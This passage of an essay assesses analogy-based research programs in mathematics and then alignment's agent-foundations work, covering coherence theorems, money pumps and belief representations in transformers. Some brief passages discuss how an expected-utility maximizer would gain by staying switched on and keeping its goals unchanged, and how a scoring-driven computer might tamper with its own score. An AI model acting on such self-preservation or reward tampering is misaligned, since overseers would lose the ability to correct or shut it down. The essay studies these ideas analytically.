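Lamé and Kummer both treated cyclotomic integers like ordinary ones, but only Kummer got a lasting result on Fermat's Last Theorem. They used the same analogy, so the similarity between the two kinds of integers can't explain the difference. Kummer had found the step where the analogy failed and built a replacement for it.

This and the other cases suggest six questions to ask about a research program that rests on an analogy:

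1. Has somebody proved the result in the source, and is it clear which steps carry the proof?
2. Does every step have a counterpart in the target? If not, have the researchers named the critical step?
3. Has the dictionary already produced results that people checked independently?
4. Do repairs lead to new results, or do they only protect the conjecture?
5. Did the problem exist before the analogy, so that the analogy doesn't define success?
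6. If someone claims an application, what is the bridge, meaning the argument or experiment that connects a theorem about idealized agents to actual AI systems? What observation would count against it?

Asking whether the problem came first guards against research programs that can't fail. Corfield, in *Narrative and the Rationality of Mathematical Practice*, recalls that Weil compared a mathematician to a sculptor carving hard rock, whose structure dictates the shape, but found inventing uniform spaces, a general setting for talking about nearness, more like playing with a snowman. Uniform spaces turned out to be useful, so a lack of resistance doesn't in itself make the work bad. But someone who invents both the target theory and the standard for judging it will meet very little resistance, and may mistake that for progress. The field with one element has some of this problem. Mathematicians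 have many theories of it, and the only firm way to rank them is by what they prove about ordinary mathematics.

The mathematical cases involve no claims about applications, so they can't test the question about the link between an analogy and its application. The tuning-fork picture of atoms provides a small test, because physicists looked for the spectral patterns it implied and didn't find them.

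The table gives the answers to the other five questions as an informed person might have given them before the outcome.

| Case | Source proof understood | Critical step named | Results already checked | New results from repairs | Problem came first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's sum | yes | no | decimals, Leibniz's series | none yet | yes | correct |
| Lamé's proof | not by Lamé | no | small exponents | no | yes | failed |
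| Kummer's ideal numbers | yes | yes | hand checks up to exponent 23 | yes | yes | partial proof |
| Riemann surfaces to finite fields (Weil) | yes | yes | curves of genus 1 | yes | yes | proved |
| Weil's proof to the integers | yes | yes | many, but no surface | yes | yes | no proof so far |
| Stepanov's proof to the integers | yes | yes | argument against Siegel zeros | yes | yes | proved |
| Invariant subspaces | yes | yes | operators linked to compact ones | yes | no | false |
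| Smooth Poincaré conjecture, dimension 4 | yes, by unrelated proofs | yes | topological version | yes | no | false |

### Which questions tell the cases apart

Unlike Lamé, Kummer knew how the source proof worked and where it broke. This is the clearest comparison in the table because the two cases were alike in so many other ways. Requiring that knowledge would have been a mistake with Euler, though, because nobody in 1735 had identified the critical step in his derivation. It would have meant rejecting a correct answer that agreed with every known digit.

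The list does even worse on the invariant subspace problem, where a careful person using it in 1975 would have been optimistic about a false conjecture. Mathematicians understood why matrices have eigenvectors and knew that the determinant was unavailable in infinite dimensions, and Lomonosov had just proved a major new theorem. The only unfavorable sign was that the conjecture was itself a translation of the theorem about matrices, but Dedekind's reciprocity law for polynomials and Artin's hypothesis for curves also began as translations, and both are true.

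An analogy's track record is the best guide to truth, provided one looks at which cases people had checked. Euler compared his formula with the decimals of the sum he wanted. Artin tested curves whose zeta functions have zeros, where his hypothesis could have failed. But for invariant subspaces and unique factorization, the cases people had checked were easier than the general one. A more precise test is whether the dictionary has worked in cases that lack whatever made the source easy. Alpöge had such a case before he started, in OpenAI's argument against Siegel zeros.

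It's easy to reword a question to fit outcomes you've already seen, so the sharper version needs to be tested on other cases. Some come from *OEIS Open*, in which Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. In one of them, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that going through the numbers 2ᵏ − k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on always produces every possible remainder on division by n in fewer than 2(p − 1) terms, where p is the nth prime. This is false for n = 550,172, where the remainder 63,945 is still missing after 17 million terms. The counterexample to another conjecture in the set has n above 162 trillion. Nobody would find either counterexample by trying small values, so a long run of successes in small cases is weak evidence unless there's a reason to think that large cases behave the same way.

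Wantzel's and Cauchy's attempts to defend unique factorization were unproductive, while Kummer's repair gave new theorems. But Lomonosov's work on invariant subspaces was fruitful too, so a productive repair is evidence that the work was worth doing, but much weaker evidence that the original conjecture is true.

These questions have nearly the same answers for Weil's proof and Stepanov's, so they would not have helped anyone choose between the two as a route to the integers. Nobody in 1969 could have measured the gap in either route, though it now sounds decisive that one needed a new kind of space and the other only a substitute for one operation.

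### How often conjectures turn out to be true

The table has only eight cases, all of them famous. It omits analogies that failed too quickly to produce a paper, which may be the most common outcome. The failures it does include are also unusual, because good mathematicians put sustained work into each one.

The same bias spoiled an early attempt to measure how long conjectures last. In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland used the waiting times for 18 solved problems to estimate that there was about a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) A reader of *New Scientist*, where the estimate appeared, objected that the sample left out unsolved problems.

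Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, added unsolved conjectures. Of the 144 they took from a Wikipedia list, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The simplest model that fits is a constant 1% chance of resolution each year, or an average wait of 100 years. They stress that the data are too thin to rule out other models. The number of mathematicians has grown greatly, and the list probably misses many conjectures settled within a few decades.

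Their estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 was 41%, which is what 1% a year gives over the 53 years since Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. But by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, so a constant 1% a year for the remaining 12 gives only about 11%.

Hisano and Sornette counted proofs and disproofs together, so their figures don't show how many conjectures are true. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts a database of 1,221 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. On October 17, 2026, the database listed 336 as proved, 139 as disproved, 101 as solved in some other way and 645 as open. Of those proved or disproved, 29% were false.

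*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses a less selective sample, with one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers. AI models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed review by language models. If all 70 counterexamples are right, at most 65% of the conjectures in the sample are true. Some of the difference from Erdős's problems probably comes from scrutiny, since few people try to refute a conjecture at the end of an ordinary paper. Counterexamples may also be easier to find than proofs, in which case more of the unresolved conjectures are true.

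In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems in OpenAI's October release of 377 results, of which 78 (21%) were solved with counterexamples. The share of disproofs may be higher, because a general argument can also refute a conjecture. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), from a smaller collaboration with OpenAI, reports ten genuine solutions, including counterexamples to three positivity conjectures (claims that certain numbers are never negative).

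A famous, old conjecture can also be false. Erdős described one problem, from 1931, as perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a disproof.

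Among settled conjectures, the share that turned out to be true ranges from a bit under half in the random sample to perhaps four fifths in OpenAI's release. Nobody seems to have sorted these conjectures by why people believed them, so we have no base rate for those based on analogy. They might be true more often than average, since a similar statement is true in another setting, or less often, since translating a theorem into a new setting is so easy. I would not start much above even odds for a translated theorem with no other support.

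### What deserves the work

A theory can be worth working on even if it is unlikely to be true. Duerr and Fischer build on the philosopher Larry Laudan, who treated accepting, rejecting, pursuing and entertaining a theory as different attitudes, each with its own rules.

Corfield argues that choices about what to pursue can be rational even though nobody can prove them right. Referees reject correct papers for being dull, and committees give prizes to promising young mathematicians. If only proofs counted as rational, these decisions would be "purely whimsical choices, or worse, mere politicking". Corfield adds that Plato already complained in the *Republic* that solid geometry was underdeveloped and needed state support.

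The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge whole research programs. A program has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The program is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing another planet, and they found Neptune. They explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, which they named Vulcan, doesn't exist.

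The question about repairs applies Lakatos's idea to mathematics, with new theorems in place of new predictions. It is hard to know when to give up, because a degenerating program can recover and Lakatos set no deadline. For 57 years, Stepanov's proof did not lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for whole numbers. Any reasonable deadline would have passed long before the necessary tools existed.

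Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but that it can be rational to pursue a rival that is currently solving them faster. A theory that has solved five problems in two years may be worth working on alongside one that has solved a hundred but now solves only one a decade. This is sensible advice for a young field, but a program's early rate overstates its promise if it solves the easy problems first, as work on invariant subspaces did from 1954 to 1973.

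Nyrup's reason for pursuing an analogy is that it supplies well-understood tools, and this helps separate some of the successful analogies from the misleading ones. By this standard, dimensions 3 and 5 offered little to anyone working on smooth four-dimensional spheres, while Stepanov's proof offered number theorists a great deal. It also matters whether anyone understands the source proof, because a theorem known only as a fact can give us hope for a similar result in the target but no tools for proving it.

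Duerr and Fischer take their trade-off between benefits and costs from Charles Peirce, who wanted an "economy of research". They call their account virtue-economic because it measures benefits and costs in terms of theoretical virtues, such as explanatory power, coherence and simplicity. Competent scientists estimate which virtues an idea is likely to have if people develop it, and weigh them against each other. Their weights must fit their judgments about other cases, usually well-known ones. One can use the result to decide whether an idea is worth any effort, or whether it deserves funding more than a rival does.

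The account doesn't specify how to weigh its criteria, so two competent people can disagree without either being irrational. Judgment is also harder in a small field, because most of the people competent to judge an idea are already working on it. Requiring consistency helps a little, since someone who counts elegance in favor of their own program must also count it in favor of the elegant programs they dismissed.

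### An unlikely conjecture in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a translated theorem has a 5% chance of being true and that proving it would be worth 40 years of a researcher's ordinary work. A serious attempt takes five years and succeeds half the time if the theorem is true. On average, the attempt returns 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 year of value for five years of work, so it's a bad idea.

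Suppose a month-long test rejects 95% of false conjectures and no true ones. Out of 1,000 such conjectures, all 50 true ones pass, along with about 48 of the 950 false ones. A conjecture that passes is therefore about 51% likely to be true, and a five-year attempt on it returns about ten years of value.

Testing all 1,000 conjectures takes about 83 years of work, and attempting the 98 that pass takes another 490. The return is 50 × 0.5 × 40 = 1,000 years, well above the total of about 570 years spent. It is therefore worth spending a month testing each conjecture and five more years on each one that passes, even though it wasn't worth spending five years on every conjecture.

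With these numbers, the test has to reject at least 86% of false conjectures, or the long attempt will lose time. If it rejected only half of them, a conjecture that passed would still be less than 10% likely to be true. For a translated theorem, a good candidate for the test is the smallest case in which the critical step is actually missing. Kummer's hand calculations for λ = 23 were a test of this kind, but a false conjecture would have passed the calculations for smaller primes.

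A conjecture that is probably true can be a much worse use of research time. If it is 95% likely to be true, but nobody has a method for proving it and five years of work has a one in fifty chance of producing a proof, the expected benefit is 0.95 × 0.02 × 40 years, or about nine months.

The calculation is harsh in counting a failed attempt as worthless. Lomonosov's theorem is still true and useful even though the general conjecture turned out to be false. Including the value of such by-products would strengthen the case for pursuit, especially of programs whose repairs produce results that other people can use.

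### When AI can test conjectures

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, and a price per success leaves out the cost of the failed attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this problem by fixing the list in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled them. Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, at roughly $10,000 per success, and the other models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to three proofs and two disproofs, for more than $220,000 altogether. By contrast,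 Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the encyclopedia's 492 conjectures, and its successful attempts cost $10 on average.

Solutions to the hard problems soon came faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year, the expected wait for the first solution would have been about 18 months.

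This changes the numbers in the example a great deal. Suppose an AI attempt costs as much as one week of the researcher's time, and finds a proof only 3% of the time when the conjecture is true. It returns 0.05 × 0.03 × 40 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks, for the equivalent of one week. Nobody needs a preliminary test, and a 5% chance of truth is no longer a reason to ignore a conjecture. Disproofs add to the return because they stop people from spending years on something false. Models can also help carry an established method into a new setting, which *What the Machine Invented* (2026) identifies as one of the recurring patterns in OpenAI's release.

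The case for starting a five-year attempt by hand gets weaker. Anyone who had begun one in August on one of those 17 conjectures would have done about ten weeks of work. Being first to know the answer is a poor reason to start, though there can still be good ones, such as learning the subject or wanting a proof that people understand.

All of this requires a precise statement. In the benchmarks, the model is given a conjecture in Lean to prove or disprove. A young theory often has no such statement because its researchers are still arguing about the definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them. So automated proving helps a research program much more once its researchers have written out their dictionary, identified the critical step, and can state their conjecture.

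When a theorem took a year to prove, a steady supply of new ones was a fair sign that a program was progressive in Lakatos's sense. A group with a good AI model can now produce theorems about almost any set of definitions, so their number is little evidence of progress, and Laudan's rate of progress has the same problem. Better evidence is that someone outside the program needed the result, or that it answers a question asked beforehand.

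A failed search for a counterexample is informative only if the model would probably have found one if one existed. A model without the right invariant could miss an exotic four-dimensional sphere, just as topologists did. A proof can't show that its definitions describe real AI systems, so faster mathematics doesn't make that any easier to establish.

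## From theorems about ideal agents to claims about AI systems

Once Wiles and Taylor had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody had to check whether it holds for actual integers. Geometry is different, because people also use it to describe the world. The angles of a Euclidean triangle always add up to 180°, but physicists have to find out whether three light rays in space form a Euclidean triangle. Near a star, the triangle they form is not exactly Euclidean.

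Alignment researchers are in the same position as those physicists. Even a fully repaired theorem about agents concerns mathematical objects that have beliefs, options and preferences by definition. A current AI system is a neural network, a collection of numbers adjusted by training, and none of those numbers is labeled "belief" or "preference". Alignment researchers must therefore make a second transfer, from the target theory to the machine, which can fail even if every theorem is correct.

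### Chess, diamonds and rockets

Defenders of the field often answer this worry with examples from the history of science. In 2015 Nate Soares gave a careful version on behalf of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work in agent foundations. His argument has four premises:

1. Trial and error alone can't make a smarter-than-human system safe.
2. Some problems in designing such a system would remain even with unlimited computing power.
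3. Solving these problems in principle supplies concepts that practical designs need.
4. Researchers have successfully laid this kind of foundation before.

To support the first premise, Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillating circuit. One solution used none of the capacitors that a human designer would rely on. The tracks on the circuit board acted as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Engineers who tested the design in a simulation would have missed this unless they had thought to simulate radio waves.

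The second premise depends on a thought experiment about a computer the size of Jupiter. Such a computer could learn almost any task in which a sealed box outputs a score. It would treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with what it has seen, and take the actions that the remaining programs predict will score highest. The box has to be sealed because otherwise the computer's best plan would probably be to break in and change the score.

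Now suppose the goal is to fill the universe with diamond. No box outputs a score for this goal, so the computer would have to look inside its own hypotheses and count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. It would also have to keep counting correctly after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this, even with a computer that large.

Soares's main example for the third premise is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, and no move in chess does. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to the end, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backward, assuming both players choose their best moves. No computer could finish this calculation.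 But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed some of those lines part of the way and estimated how good the resulting positions were. Soares's point is that someone who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to write a chess program.

He supports the fourth premise by citing Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a rigorous foundation after centuries of paradoxes.

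Chess is an unusually favorable example because the second transfer loses nothing. The rules define the game completely, so Shannon's tree describes real chess rather than an idealization of it. No one has a similarly complete set of rules for pursuing goals in the physical world.

Language fits Soares's argument less well. He noted that a sealed box could also score conversations, so people knew how to solve language by brute force, although practical systems were far behind. Language models now converse fluently, and their developers achieved this by training large networks on text rather than by approximating the brute-force method. The developers do use probability theory throughout, which supports his other example. None of this weakens the first premise, since the developers often can't predict what their models will do.

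Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a similar case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, a researcher, worries that nobody knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon. Her institute studies how fast an ideal cannonball must travel to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. An acquaintance objects that nobody plans to launch anything from a cannon. Beth answers that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so the failure to solve it shows that researchers are missing something basic.

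The cannonball stands for "tiling" agents, which keep their goals as they build successors. Another of Beth's problems, adding up ever smaller vectors, stands for uncertainty about mathematical facts. These analogies explain why someone would study such agents without expecting to build one, but they don't match any theorem about cannonballs to a theorem about agents.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that Newtonian mechanics would have been very useful for a first trip to the Moon, but points out that many other problems were at least as hard. Also, Beth's alarm at being unable to solve the cannonball problem is justified only if a Moon landing requires the theory behind it, and people built working steam engines before they had thermodynamics. Beth can reply that a failed steam engine doesn't destroy the world, but her argument then depends on the premise that trial and error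 is too dangerous.

Studying the cannonball helps with the rocket because both obey the same law of gravity. Readers of the dialogue already know that law, but the characters don't, and alignment researchers are in the characters' position. One defender of the dialogue wrote that it was meant to clarify MIRI's view, not to argue that the view is right.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the second transfer. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for MIRI's theoretical work. He was most convinced by the argument that people who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

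Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better ones would apply to actual systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. Practical systems would have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI needed.

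He gave about a 20% chance that the theory, if it matured and people did little other alignment research, would significantly help in building aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other methods to provide much of the same benefit, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Few AI researchers championed the research, and Dewey also counted this against it. This is weaker evidence than the rest, as he partly recognized. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a major step forward in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

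A 10% chance of being useful can justify a lot of work on a theory if there is an easy way to test it, and Dewey suggested one. If the theory was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to existing AI, especially if the two turned out to be similar. The leading systems of 2026 are similar to those of 2017 in that both are neural networks, so his test is more relevant now than when he proposed it.

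### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered a deeper reason for doubt in a 2018 essay on what he called realism about rationality. He suspected that agent foundations researchers thought of rationality as like momentum, but that it was more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity, and people can prove theorems about it. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can calculate an organism's fitness from a short list of traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

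Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, agreed that rationality was closer to fitness but said this mattered much less than Ngo thought. He argued that biologists who had noticed the similarities among animals but had no theory of evolution would surely want one, even though its central concept, fitness, is loose. He compared critics of MIRI to biologists who said they didn't need such a theory.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that an imprecise theory supports only one level of work built on it. For example, evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but that conclusion is a direct application of the theory. Software can support many levels. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't have to think about the machine code underneath, because the addition practically always works, so other programmers can build on that program, and still others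 can build on theirs. Shah thought AI systems were at least two levels above anything MIRI was likely to produce.

Daniel Filan objected that people have built successful companies on theories of management and successful governments on theories of liberty, though none of these theories is remotely exact. Shah counted the companies and governments as one level above the theories. Filan argued more convincingly that a theory can support several levels if its users know how large its errors are. Transistors sometimes fail, but computers still work because engineers design for a certain rate of failure. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would come with useful limits on its errors, since theories of deep learning mostly did not.

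Vanessa Kosoy thought the comparison was wrong, because biologists do study evolution with mathematical models. She compared an abstract theory of intelligence to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. If the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, a programmer knows to settle for small or special cases. In cryptography, engineers use the same kind of theory to learn which guarantees they can hope for, although they still have to get the implementation right. Kosoy expected a theory of intelligence to be especially useful for safety because she thought the main danger came from a very general feature of optimization, not from the details of any machine.

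A commenter replied that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The usual way to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 1,000³, or a billion, multiplications. A more complicated method reduces the exponent to about 2.8, which gives roughly 250 million if one ignores constant factors, and the methods that get it below 2.4 are much more complicated still. Intelligence could be like this. Kosoy answered that there is either a best exponent, which an understandable algorithm achieves, or an endless series of increasingly complicated algorithms, and that mathematicians could hope to prove which is true. But a proof that the series is endless would be little help to someone inspecting one algorithm in it, as people studying a trained network usually are.

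Ngo later argued more precisely that a concept can make sense in ordinary cases and stop making sense when taken to the limit. Some animals are fitter than others, but it isn't clear what a perfectly fit animal would be, and real animals are not approximations of one. If perfect rationality is similar, theorems about ideal agents don't describe anything that real systems get closer to as they improve. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that recent work on logical induction was about how a limited reasoner improves, and that much of agent foundations was an attempt to deconstruct the idea of perfect rationality.

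In a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*, Ngo wrote that he now held a view very close to the one he had once criticized.

Shah and Demski agreed that they disagreed about whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. The answer may differ between parts of the theory. A theory of how a system forms beliefs might be precise even if every theory of its goals is imprecise.

### Neither mathematics nor science

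In the post that Ngo was commenting on, Altair argues that agent foundations is about something in the world, so it isn't pure mathematics, but that it isn't an ordinary science either. Altair compares it to computer science. The nature of computation doesn't depend on what a computer is made from, so once people had the right definition, they could prove important results without experiments. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

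An anonymous commenter on the post disputes this comparison, arguing that computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas with a neat formal theory. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, many similar-looking ones don't, and researchers can tell them apart only by checking them against evidence. People remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. The commenter adds that researchers most need to know which parts of a system's behavior an agent model describes well, and that this requires data.

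Another commenter, aysja, replied that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many basic concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines, and that most experiments fail too. The anonymous critic answered that failed experiments are valuable because they show people which ideas to drop. This is right about Einstein, whose theories survived tests they could have failed, but less convincing about Turing machines, which nobody adopted because of an experiment.

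Altair gave Turing as an example, writing that he developed his theory to build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a question in pure logic, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements are provable, and that his work on actual machines came later. Altair said the claim had only been an impression. Turing's work is therefore not a precedent for developing a theory to meet an engineering need, though it is still a good example of a theory that turned out to meet one.

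When pressed, Altair said the aim was a theory with testable predictions about present and near-future systems, but that after a little over three years of work there was no theory to test. That is reasonable for a young project, but outsiders can't yet distinguish this project from one that will never produce a testable theory.

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Cole Wyeth mentioned having predicted that language models would, without extra training, do fairly well on data drawn from this mixture of programs, and they apparently did. Wyeth called the connection very loose, but the result is the kind of evidence Dewey had asked for.

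### Can an AI system afford not to maximize utility?

The field's best-known argument from a theorem to a claim about AI systems starts with a result in economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed conditions on an agent's preferences. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The other conditions concern gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all the conditions exactly when its choices maximize expected utility for some assignment of utilities.

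People concerned about AI use this theorem to argue that capable systems will maximize expected utility. This would matter a great deal, because a system with almost any fixed utility function can usually get more utility by staying switched on and keeping the function unchanged. But the theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions, so the argument also needs a reason to think that capable systems will meet them. The proposed reason is that agents that don't meet them can be exploited.

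Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with the classic case of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it owns A and will pay a cent for any trade it likes. It pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but three cents less, and someone can repeat the trades until its money is gone. A money-pump argument tries to show that, in some situation, an otherwise rational agent with a certain flaw would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew which offers were coming.

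This is a good argument against circular preferences. Completeness, the condition Elliott Thornley attacks in *There are no coherence theorems*, is harder to defend.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a violin, and still has none when someone adds €10 to the painting. So it isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would then choose the painting. It does prefer the painting with €10 to the painting alone. Now suppose it starts with the painting and €10, and someone offers to swap these for the violin, and then the violin for the painting alone. The agent's preferences don't rule out either trade, but if it makes both, it loses €10.

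Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. By taking the violin, it turned down the painting with €10. The painting alone is worse than that, so the agent keeps the violin. It loses nothing, and it never has to act against its preferences, because it had none between the violin and the painting alone. An agent can therefore violate completeness without being exploited. Such an agent can't be an expected-utility maximizer, since those always have complete preferences.

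More generally, Thornley argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, which needs no assumptions about the world, they depend on substantive claims about what agents will do when they face certain offers.

One reply was that a money pump, combined with a result in statistics called the complete class theorem, does give a coherence theorem. Roughly, under the complete class theorem, any decision rule that no other rule beats in every situation maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. Thornley answered that the money pump only rules out circular preferences, and transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

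Others suggested that a capable agent would notice the gaps in its preferences and fill them. Thornley responded that if the agent knows a bad option is coming, the rule already keeps it from choosing that option, and if it doesn't know, the prospect can't give it a reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might still want to fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but those designers are people, who could deliberately build agents with incomplete preferences.

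*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) considers an agent that values only the final state, in a setting where the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. Some restriction on what an agent can value is necessary, because otherwise any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history the agent produces and 0 to every other. Under this restriction, behavior can be inconsistent. Suppose an agent steers toward outcome P in one state when it could have reached Q, and toward Q in another state when it could have reached P. No values for P and Q make both choices strictly best. But the restriction excludes any agent that cares how it reaches an outcome, such as one that refuses to lie.

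Thornley's rule also has the practical weakness of depending on memory. Suppose a company runs two copies of an AI system that don't share memory. The first chooses a violin over a painting plus €10, and the second chooses a painting over a violin plus €10. Neither copy breaks the rule, but the company gets a violin and a painting when it could have had both plus €20. This gives the company a reason to make the copies coordinate or to train them to have more complete preferences. It doesn't show that training will make their preferences more complete, or that they will end up with a utility function over everything in the world.

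The theorem is exact, but applying it to AI systems depends on whether training fills gaps in their preferences, and money-pump arguments can't settle that. Researchers could look for gaps directly by finding pairs of options between which a model chooses inconsistently, adding a small bonus to one option, and checking whether the model then chooses that option consistently. They could also test whether more capable models have fewer gaps.

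### A triangle inside a transformer

Theories of belief have done better. Computational mechanics, which grew out of physics, studies what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues used it to predict a pattern inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden process. For example, suppose a process has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to either of the others with probability 5% each. It then prints the new state's letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer sees only the letters.

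An ideal observer handles this by Bayesian updating. Suppose it starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After the letter A, it gives the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If the next letter is also A, these become about 97.5%, 1.3% and 1.3%. If it is B instead, they become about 36%, 59% and 5%. Each set of three probabilities adds up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs after many different sequences gives a fractal pattern.

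The theory specifies which beliefs an ideal predictor should have, but it doesn't imply that a transformer will represent them, since a transformer only gets feedback on its predictions of the next symbol. Shai and colleagues conjectured that it would, and in a simple form. At each position in a sequence, the network's internal activity is a list of numbers. They looked for a linear map, meaning weighted sums of those numbers, that would turn each list into the corresponding point in the triangle, and they found one that reproduced the fractal. The pattern became clearer as training went on.

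In this process, the probabilities of the three possible next letters are enough to work out the belief, so a network might contain the triangle just because it has to output those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that prints two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. In this second process, two observers can have different beliefs but make the same prediction for the next symbol. Suppose both know where they are in the cycle, and one has just seen a first bit of 0 and the other a first bit of 1. Both expect a 0 or a 1 next with equal probability. But if the next bit is 1, the observer who saw 0 expects another 1 after it, while the observer who saw 1 expects a 0.

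The network also represented such differences, but across several layers instead of in the last one. This makes sense, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction. This result is much better evidence for the theory, since the network kept information about the more distant future that it didn't need for its next prediction.

In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found a critical step in connecting the theory of ideal prediction to transformers. An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, with each update depending on the last. A transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols in parallel and adds up their contributions, so a single attention layer can't carry out the full calculation. Piotrowski and colleagues modified the equations for ideal prediction to respect this limit. The new equations predicted in detail how much the network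 attends to earlier symbols, and also the distorted pattern of beliefs that the first layer produces, which later parts of the network bring closer to the ideal one. This is a repair in the same sense as Kummer's, and it gave predictions that the original theory did not.

The experiments worked partly because the researchers had written the hidden process and could calculate the correct pattern. Nobody can do this for the text that large language models learn from. A large model's activity at each token also consists of thousands of numbers, so a search for triangles will probably find some by chance. A convincing result would have to show that where a point lies in the triangle helps predict what comes next, and that moving the activity toward a corner changes the output accordingly.

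It's also unclear which shape to look for. Five independent processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵, or 243, combined states, so a complete map of beliefs about them needs 242 dimensions. Five separate triangles, one for each process, hold the same information in ten dimensions. Real text has a vast number of overlapping causes that aren't independent, so separate triangles would lose some of the information. A theory of beliefs in large models has to predict which information a network will lose.

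Even then, the theory would cover only prediction. A language model that predicts text about a chess player has to keep track of what the player wants, but this doesn't show whether a system built from the model wants anything. To determine that, researchers would need a theory of preferences that specifies what to look for inside a network as precisely as the triangle does for beliefs.

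## Extending logic and probability to reasoners with limited computation

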